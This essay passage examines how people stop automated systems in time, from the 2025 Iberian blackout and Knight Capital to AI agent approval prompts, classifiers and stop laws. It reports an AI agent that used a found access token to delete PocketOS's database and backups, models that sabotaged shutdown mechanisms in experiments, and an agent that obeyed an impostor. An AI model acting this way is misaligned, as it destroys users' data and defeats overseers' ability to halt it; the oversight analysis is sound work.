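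The table combines the panel's times with the fuller account in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise. Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects and takes 355 megawatts of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect: 727 megawatts |
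| 12:33:17–18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect: 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the grid has collapsed |

The collapse came 27 seconds after the Granada trip. Renewable plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, and the voltage at neighbouring plants rose until their relays disconnected them too. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) reports that the generation lost at Granada had been absorbing 165 megavolt-amperes of reactive power.

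Just before that trip, the voltage on the main grid near Granada was 417.9 kilovolts, below the 435 that Spanish rules allowed. But a plant's relay measures voltage inside the plant or on the smaller network behind it. The voltage there can be too high even when operators' screens show an acceptable value for the main grid. The panel also found that many relays had settings that didn't match the requirements. Some disconnected their plants at voltages the plants were supposed to withstand, or did so without the short delay that lets a brief spike pass.

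These relays exist to protect each plant's own equipment. A single trip would have done little harm to the grid, but together the trips brought it down. Trading firms had a similar effect on the market during the 2010 Flash Crash, when each sensibly stopped its own programs.

Load shedding began as planned in both countries. Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout in Spain* reports that the frequency had dropped to 48 hertz. But the cause was still high voltage, and cutting off customers raised the voltage slightly further. Bialek explains that it disconnected equipment that absorbed reactive power and also reduced the load on the lines, both of which tend to raise the voltage. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had already said that its defence systems worked as planned but couldn't contain an incident of this kind.

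More inertia from heavier spinning machines would have slowed the fall in frequency. But *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, and Power Magazine both report the panel's finding that even much more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe.

### What operators could have done

Once the voltage began to climb at 12:32, people had almost no chance of stopping it. Staff connected Spain's shunt reactors by hand, and each connection took time to decide on and carry out. Albustami and Taha note that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, when only automatic equipment could have limited the voltage.

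Operators had a better chance to act in the ten minutes between the end of the second swing and the rise in voltage. At 12:32, only about 58 percent of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was connected, partly because operators had disconnected some reactors during the swings, when the voltage dipped too low. If they had connected more reactors in those ten minutes, the voltage would have started rising from a lower level. The panel's simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the collapse.

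This is easier to see in hindsight. The voltage had settled below 420 kilovolts and the swings had stopped. If the swings had returned, extra reactors could have pulled the voltage too low again. According to a commentary from the Greek business school Alba, the planning checks for the day had found no violations and the regional coordination centres had declared the system secure. Operators had also ordered one more conventional power station to start up and help control the voltage, but it wasn't ready in time.

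Albustami and Taha have built software that might have warned them. For each possible event, such as the loss of one plant, it calculates the voltage at every relay over the next moments and predicts which relays would trip. They tested it on simulated grids, including one with 2,000 nodes that reproduces how the Iberian blackout spread. The software flagged every event that led to a second trip within the time the relays take to act.

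A simulation supplies the settings of all the relays, but Spanish operators couldn't even see many small solar plants. The software can set bounds on missing data, and it reports when it has too little data to classify a plant as safe. On the Spanish grid it might have reported this for a great many plants, and operators would have had to decide how seriously to take those reports.

### Software that has to warn people in time

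A warning needs to come early enough for somebody to act on it. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest that the French grid operator RTE and its partners built around this requirement. It attracted 100 participants, whose software had to run a simulated grid through 24 separate weeks in five-minute steps. An opposing program disconnected lines at unpredictable moments. A run ended as soon as any customers lost power.

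In this contest, unlike earlier ones in the series, the software could also raise an alarm to call for a human operator. Operating costs made up 70 percent of the score and alarms 30 percent. Software that avoided a blackout got all 100 alarm points. If a blackout happened, the points depended on how many minutes earlier the alarm had come. With *m* for the minutes of warning, the formula was

*points = 100 × (1 − |35 − m| / 25)*

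The organisers judged an alarm 35 minutes before a blackout ideal because it gives an operator time to study the problem and make an informed decision. An alarm 20 minutes ahead earned 40 points. Alarms more than an hour ahead didn't count, nor did those in the last 10 minutes, which left too little time for a study. Software that gave no valid alarm before a blackout lost 200 points. The software also had to identify which of three areas was in trouble, and it lost a third of its points if it got the area wrong.

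To keep programs from raising alarms constantly, the organisers gave the operator an attention budget. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget refilled at one and a half units a day, up to a maximum of three. After three alarms in a row, a program had to wait about 16 hours before it could raise another. A program that used its daily allowance at random would cover only about 75 minutes of each day, or 5 percent, with valid warnings.

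The leading programs used different methods to time their alarms. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that one raised an alarm when it couldn't clear an overloaded line, and another combined fixed rules with a neural network. The first method is sensible but may warn late. In the simulation, a line disconnects automatically after about 15 minutes of overload. If a blackout follows at once, an alarm raised at the start of the overload earns only 20 points.

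Under these rules, the ideal time to warn of the Iberian blackout was 11:58, five minutes before the first swing. An alarm at the start of that swing would have earned about 82 points, and one at the end of the second swing only about 6. A warning after 12:23 would have been too late, even though the voltage didn't begin its final climb until 12:32. A useful warning would have required software that could recognise a vulnerable grid while every voltage was still within its limits.

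The contest rewards programs for calling a person early, but no human operators took part, so it doesn't test whether that person would make a better decision than the program. Marot and colleagues say that later contests may change the 35 minutes.

### Is agreeing to a rule as good as agreeing to each action?

A person who has agreed to a rule has arguably agreed to everything the machine does under it. Someone who sets up a monthly rent transfer doesn't expect the bank to ask again every month. A person writing a rule also has more time than one approving each action, and can consult experts and run tests.

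But even with more time, people can approve rules without checking them, just as they can approve single actions. Knight's compliance staff reviewed the firm's controls in 2011, mostly by listing the existing ones and confirming that they worked. They did not consider what would happen if the order router went wrong. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate about the controls after eight senior employees had signed certificates of their own. None of them noticed that the chief executive's certificate was worded wrongly and certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule.

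Even a careful person can't foresee every case when setting a rule in advance. The tenant knows what next month's rent payment will look like, but the engineers who planned Spain's load shedding had a power shortage in mind, and the blackout of April 2025 was the first of its kind (ENTSO-E, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, 2026). They had agreed to disconnect customers to save the grid. It would be odd to say they had also agreed to disconnect them when this would raise a voltage that was already too high.

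Knight's controls had a similar gap. One of them rejected orders priced more than 9.5 percent away from the market, but it didn't apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the opening, including all 212 orders that started the trouble.

Rules also go out of date while the machine keeps enforcing them. Exchanges first set their trading halts at a fixed number of index points, so as share prices rose, the fall needed to trigger a halt went from serious to ordinary. Spain's rules for renewable plants were written when conventional power stations could steady the grid, but on the day of the blackout wind and solar supplied about 70 percent of the power and only ten conventional stations were helping to control the voltage. Somebody has to review a rule to catch such changes, whereas a person who approves each action at least sees it under present conditions.

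The hardest objection to answer is that many devices may follow the same rule at once. Many rooftop solar systems switch themselves off when the local voltage is too high. This is harmless for one house, but if each system produces 5 kilowatts, 20,000 of them switching off together remove 100 megawatts. Data from two manufacturers show that rooftop systems did switch off as the voltage rose that day. Small generators can also react together to a fast change in frequency, which their protection may mistake for disconnection from the grid. IEEE Electrification (2020) reports that this happened during the British power cut of 9 August 2019. Each owner or manufacturer had accepted a setting for one device, but nobody had agreed to the combined effect of thousands of devices.

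Agreeing to a rule is therefore as good as agreeing to each action it triggers only in the kinds of cases its author had in mind. In other cases, nobody has really agreed to the action, and the damage depends on what the machine can do before a person checks.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* requires fast actions to be reversible, which helps because the people who set limits in advance can't foresee every case. They can still make sure that a mistake in an unforeseen case is small and that somebody can undo it. The paper calls the set of permitted fast actions an "action envelope" and requires people to audit afterwards what the machine did inside it. It also requires a named person to own the thresholds, so that updating them is somebody's job.

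This would have worked well at Knight. The trades were hard to reverse, and a strict envelope would have kept the router from making billions of dollars' worth of them without a person's approval. Blocking orders is easy to reverse, since the firm can start trading again once it has checked for problems. The limit only had to keep a running total of trades, so nobody needed to anticipate Power Peg or a missed server.

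The reply is weaker for power grids. A grid operator can't forbid load shedding just because it is irreversible, since doing nothing may black out the whole country. Disconnecting one town for an hour is less harmful, but restoring the power doesn't undo the harm to people in its lifts and operating theatres. Disconnections also have to be reversible when many devices trip together. A single solar plant can be reconnected within minutes, but when enough of them tripped at once in 2025, some regions of Spain waited as long as 16 hours for power.

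Grid operators therefore have to test their rules together by simulating what happens when every relay follows its own setting, and repeat the test as the grid changes. The panel recommends checking plants' protection settings against the needs of the whole system. It also wants small solar systems to stay connected through short periods of high voltage, and defence plans to respond to fast changes in voltage as well as frequency. Enlit, an energy news outlet, adds that operators should keep larger margins for such changes and set their alarms accordingly.

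Some of the panel's proposals fit the envelope closely. One is that operators should let shunt reactors connect automatically instead of waiting for staff to switch them. A reactor that connects by mistake lowers the voltage somewhat, and a person or another automatic rule can disconnect it. People would choose the voltage at which it connects, and could review that choice after every use. According to Bialek, Spain has also begun to let renewable plants help control the voltage. But the panel can't enforce its recommendations, so each grid operator and national regulator has to decide whether to adopt them.

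## Stopping an AI agent in time

Unlike a relay, an AI agent can usually wait for a person, so its user can approve its actions one at a time, approve a class of them in advance, or let it work and interrupt when something looks wrong.

### Prompts, rules and interruptions

When Claude Code asks for approval of each action, it shows the user a command and waits. If nobody answers, the command doesn't run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the weakness of this arrangement is "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The post reported that users accept 93 percent of prompts, and the company later gave a figure of 97 percent.

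A user who tires of the prompts can write a rule that lets the agent run a class of commands without asking. A rule for Python, a programming language, allows anything the agent can write in Python, including a program that deletes every file it can reach. Other rules allow little, such as one for a program that tidies the layout of code. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule. According to Anthropic, 5 percent allow any command, and another 43 percent have rules like the one for Python, which it considers nearly as broad.

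These rules are poor advance limits because they name a tool without limiting what the agent may do with it. A rule that allows Python doesn't cap the damage the way the hosting company's limit of 20 deletions a day does.

Many users go further and switch the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and the user can then only watch and interrupt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 percent of the agent's work steps, compared with 5 percent for new users.

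Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who found the agent hard to supervise may have stopped using it long before their 750th session. The figures also don't show how many interruptions came before any harm, since users interrupt for many reasons, such as changing their minds.

An early warning would help users stop an agent in time. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites a study of agents that stray from their task through a series of small, sensible-looking steps. A simple monitor detected about 95 percent of the violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. Half of all tool calls finish within 0.3 seconds, so four of them may take little more than a second, plus the time the model needs between calls. A program could pause the agent in that time and alert its user, but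 a user who had to read the warning before pausing it would often be too late.

### A program as the approver

Anthropic's automatic mode replaces the user's approval with a classifier's. The classifier sees what the user asked for and what the agent is about to do, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A fast filter checks each action first and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, a slower check reasons about it and makes the final decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually looks for another way to do the task.

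The fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, while the two checks together blocked 0.4 percent. Adding the second check also increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. Anthropic tested both checks together on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and they missed 17 percent, or about nine.

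In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The person who gave the instruction should be better at catching this kind of mistake than a program that has to infer what she meant.

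The experiment with 1,053 paid testers shows how rarely people use that advantage. The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6 percent), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Only six of the commands that people blocked got past the classifier, so using both would have stopped only 943.

The commands in that experiment were clearly dangerous, and the testers had not given the agent its task, so they had no special knowledge of what its user wanted. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how a careful engineer would review a change to her own company's systems. Anthropic accepts this and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

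### Nine seconds and 48 hours

Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that on 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for running car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent deleted the database and its backups with one request to Railway, which hosted them, and that "it took 9 seconds".

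The agent had been working on a routine task in a test environment. It found an access token, a digital key, on a developer's computer. The token was valid for a long time and gave access to the whole account, so Railway's system treated the agent's request like any other program's.

A person who deleted the database through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to restore it. Deletion requests from programs took effect at once and could not be undone. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that customers' automated scripts had relied on requests being carried out as sent. As a result, people had no time to correct a mistake made by a program, which can destroy a database in seconds, much faster than a person would.

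Railway recovered the data. It also announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that it had extended the 48-hour undo period to requests from programs. In *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, Tom's Hardware interprets the company's account of the incident as accepting some of the blame.

An alert person watching the agent might have pressed a stop button within nine seconds, but only if she had seen that a request from a test environment was about to reach the real database. Under the new rule, she has two days, about 19,000 times as long, and doesn't have to watch. That should be plenty in a case like this, because car rental firms notice at once when their bookings disappear.

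### From an escalator to an AI agent

Even a stop button that works and is easy to reach may go unused. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them. A transit employee stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two cases can't prove that the campaign worked, but the riders in the first case had enough time to press the button.

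For Perez, the escalator is the simplest of four kinds of stopping:

| Kind of stop | Example | Who can stop it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Escalator | Anyone present | People may not press the button, or may press it needlessly |
| Sequenced | Chemical plant | Trained operators, regulators and courts | Stopping abruptly can cause an accident |
| Networked | Railway | Passengers, drivers and controllers | Stopping one train affects the others |
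| Distributed | AI agents | Developer, user and infrastructure provider, each only in part | The rest may keep running, and the agent may work around the stop |

An agent can present all of these difficulties at once. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database, and has switched off the old one but not yet switched on the new one. Stopping the agent then leaves the company with no working database, much as cutting power to a chemical reactor can leave a reaction out of control. Other programs may also keep carrying out instructions the agent has already sent.

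Perez identifies one way to stop an agent without its cooperation. The software that carries out the model's tool calls needs passwords and keys, and cancelling a key stops every action that needs it, whatever the model produces next. At PocketOS, though, people would have had to know about the key on the developer's computer to cancel it.

Such outside controls matter because instructions to the model are unreliable. In experiments that Perez cites, some models from 2025 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs so they could finish a task. The researchers had built the situations to provoke this, and the experiments don't show how common it is elsewhere. In a case of the opposite problem, an agent shut itself down and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match its owner's. A stop command therefore needs a check on who is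 giving it.

### What stopped AI in 1,213 incidents

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents under rules Perez wrote beforehand. He excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

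In 972 of these cases, about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as stopping it. For example, a security robot at a shopping mall ran into a small child in 2016 and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez counts this as a case where nothing stopped the system.

Of the 241 stops, 76 were companies' own decisions, 58 were government orders, 41 came from courts, and 34 were cutoffs by platforms or cloud providers. Only 32 were automatic cutoffs inside the running system, the kind most likely to work at machine speed.

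Perez also asked whether anyone could have stopped the system in the 972 cases where nobody did. In 340, a stop was available but nobody used it. The other 632 had a gap, which he calls legal if the means to stop the system existed but nobody had the authority to use them or make somebody else use them. He calls it technical if somebody would first have had to invent or build the means.

| Type of harm | Legal gap | Technical gap |
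|---|---|---|
| Information, such as deepfakes | 236 | 50 |
| Society | 129 | 14 |
| Money | 128 | 11 |
| Physical safety | 13 | 51 |
| All | 506 | 126 |

The overall result of four legal gaps for every technical one depends heavily on Perez's rule that the spread of fake images and similar content counts as a legal problem. He accepts that no program can reliably screen out such content beforehand, and someone who gave more weight to that limit would classify many of these cases as technical.

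The result is nearly reversed for agents. Among systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, 30 of 35 gaps were technical. Half of those 30 involved vehicles and only six involved software agents like Cursor, so the study offers little direct evidence about software agents.

Perez's figures also imply that, for such autonomous systems, an unused stop was more common than a missing one. His database contains 120 incidents with these systems. Somebody or something stopped 38 of them, and another 35 were gaps, where no stop was available. In the remaining 47, a stop was available and nobody used it. The figures don't show how many of the 47 resemble the escalator, where people had plenty of time, and how many left someone a second or two to react.

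### How far to trust the count

The database collects incidents in which something went wrong, and cases where people stopped a system before it did any harm are rarely reported. If people had also stopped 1,000 other systems in time in unreported cases, the share of systems that weren't stopped would fall from 80 percent to 44 percent. Perez's figure therefore describes reported incidents and doesn't measure how often stopping works in general.

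In 80 percent of incidents, the two models agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system. Chance could account for much of this agreement, because most incidents had no stop. Two coders who each answered "no stop" four times out of five at random would agree at least 64 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.46. On whether a stop had been possible, the models agreed in 60 percent of cases, and kappa was only 0.32. Perez notes that kappa can look too low when most cases fall into one category, as they do for the first question.

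Perez settled disagreements between the two models by fixed rules and decided the cases with agents or physical harm himself. He also re-examined 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed five. He had picked difficult ones, so the models' overall error rate is probably lower, but evidently both models can agree and be wrong. The legal and technical labels are the least certain, because he has no figure for how well the models agreed on them.

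The most reliable finding is that most reported incidents had no stop. If Perez had resolved the disputed cases the other way, the share without one would have risen to about 86 percent.

### Legal duties to stop AI systems

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found that seven contain binding requirements for stopping AI. Four apply to a service or its use, for example by letting a regulator suspend a chatbot service. Only the other three, the EU's AI Act, a South Korean law and a Vietnamese law, provide for stopping a system that is already running. The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind include commitments to delay or withhold new models, but none covers stopping a model already in operation.

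Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that human overseers can intervene or interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Stopping safely is hard for an agent that is halfway through moving a database. The article sets no time limit for halting, and Perez criticises the Act for leaving open who may order a stop and on what evidence.

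The duty does not apply yet. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, many agents will fall outside the rules. A system counts as high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or if its provider intends it for one of eight areas, such as access to education. The rules could cover an agent for sorting university applications, but probably not one for writing a web shop's software.

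South Korea's law lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or health, unless the company has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government and no office is responsible for using it. In Vietnam, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system if there is a serious incident, and the authorities can also order a suspension.

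The United States has no law of this kind, but in June 2026 its government used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Axios, which Perez cites, reported that the company had 90 minutes to do so. An official order can evidently work within hours if one company runs the service and can switch it off. But this order came three days after Fable 5's public release, and a 90-minute shutdown would be too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

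### Approve everything, or set limits and audit

Some people would still require a person to approve every action. The best argument for this is that the user knows what she asked for, and most of the classifier's mistakes are about that.

Hardly anyone keeps reading the approval prompts. The testers missed more than 86 percent of clearly dangerous commands, and real users switch the prompts off or write rules to get around them. A company that requires approval for every action may therefore get less human judgement than one that requires it rarely. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a week and 20 affect live systems, its user can review those 20 carefully.

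Someone or something then has to pick out the right 20 actions. The PocketOS agent was doing routine work in a test environment, and a system that sorted actions by where the agent was working might not have flagged the deletion for a person to review. Sorting actions by what they can destroy would be safer.

A second group would replace most approvals with limits set in advance and audits afterwards. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people shouldn't have to monitor a machine in detail, but should step in only occasionally and in a way that lets it resume its work. His example is a driver who pauses an automatic parking system while small children walk past. An emergency stop would end the manoeuvre, and having to approve every turn of the wheel would defeat the purpose of the system.

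*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight that works at several speeds. A radiologist might correct one AI-written report before anyone acts on it, and a designer might study weeks of reports to see whether the system is getting worse. A compliance officer might then order the company to retrain it. The later checks can find patterns that no single report reveals, but they protect only future patients. The researchers also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent.

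Auditors need to know which agents exist. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register in which each agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose, no more permissions than that purpose needs, and an expiry date. A separate system would record what each agent does. They cite a survey in which 82 percent of organisations found unapproved agents running, but warn that a company selling control tools commissioned it.

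Critics of limits and audits can point to PocketOS. The agent's task was limited to a test environment, but it found a key that gave it access to everything else. A limit that exists only in an instruction or in people's expectations doesn't restrict what the software can do, and an audit the next morning would only have recorded the loss.

This is a serious objection to careless limits, but it doesn't refute the approach. A key that worked only in the test environment would have prevented the deletion without anyone's approval, and the 48-hour undo period would have made it harmless. Requiring approval for each action has the same weakness, since it fails if the agent can reach the database by a route that doesn't trigger a prompt. Enforced limits and a way to undo mistakes are better for most of an agent's work, and approval is worth keeping for the few actions that nobody can undo.

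### Slowing the work itself

A third group wants to slow the development of AI so that people have time to check each new system. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international ability to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must improve its most advanced models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but left the details open. In Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary, the companies think the pace is too fast but that none of them can slow down alone.

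Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each company first publish two figures for every new generation of its systems. *Time to build* runs from the start of training until the system is ready for release. *Time to check* is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review whose contents it set beforehand. Suppose a company finishes a new system every four months, and one team takes six months to review each. After two years the company has built six systems and the team has reviewed three. Each new system may then inherit problems that nobody has found in the last one. The researchers call this "review debt".

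With a second team, every review could start immediately, but adding reviewers can't shorten a review whose steps have to follow one another. Each review would still finish two months after the next system was ready, so the company would have to decide about that system without the results.

Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the two numbers only as warning signs and do not claim that checking must be faster than building, because a review's length does not determine its quality. They therefore also want each company to publish a rule for what it must finish checking before it takes the next big step. Their one example of the delay they want companies to measure comes from OpenAI in 2026, where engineers noticed early signs of a security incident in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

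A company could manipulate both clocks by starting the first one late or by defining the review so narrowly that it finishes early. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want an independent supervisor to keep the clocks and the raw records. The company would keep them only until there is such a supervisor.

Competition is a harder problem than cheating. Like a stock exchange that stops selling speed, a company that pauses alone may lose its place to rivals that don't, and the world would be no safer. Amodei himself considers the stronger forms of global agreement unlikely. The companies have also made commitments that are hard to reconcile with slowing down. The Information, a news outlet, estimated that Anthropic alone signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

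This is a strong argument against expecting one company to pause, but a weak one against publishing the clocks, because publication doesn't require anyone to slow down. Publication might reveal a little about how a company trains its systems, though much less than the systems themselves do. But with no requirement to slow down, a company could publish a growing review debt and release its next system anyway. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that only a contract or a law could make the rule binding.

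Perez raises a different objection. Even if every company agreed to slow down, the slower pace would give researchers more time to examine a model before its release, but it wouldn't help anyone stop an agent that is already running. PocketOS would have lost its database in the same nine seconds if the model had come out a year later with the same flaw and the agent had found the same key.
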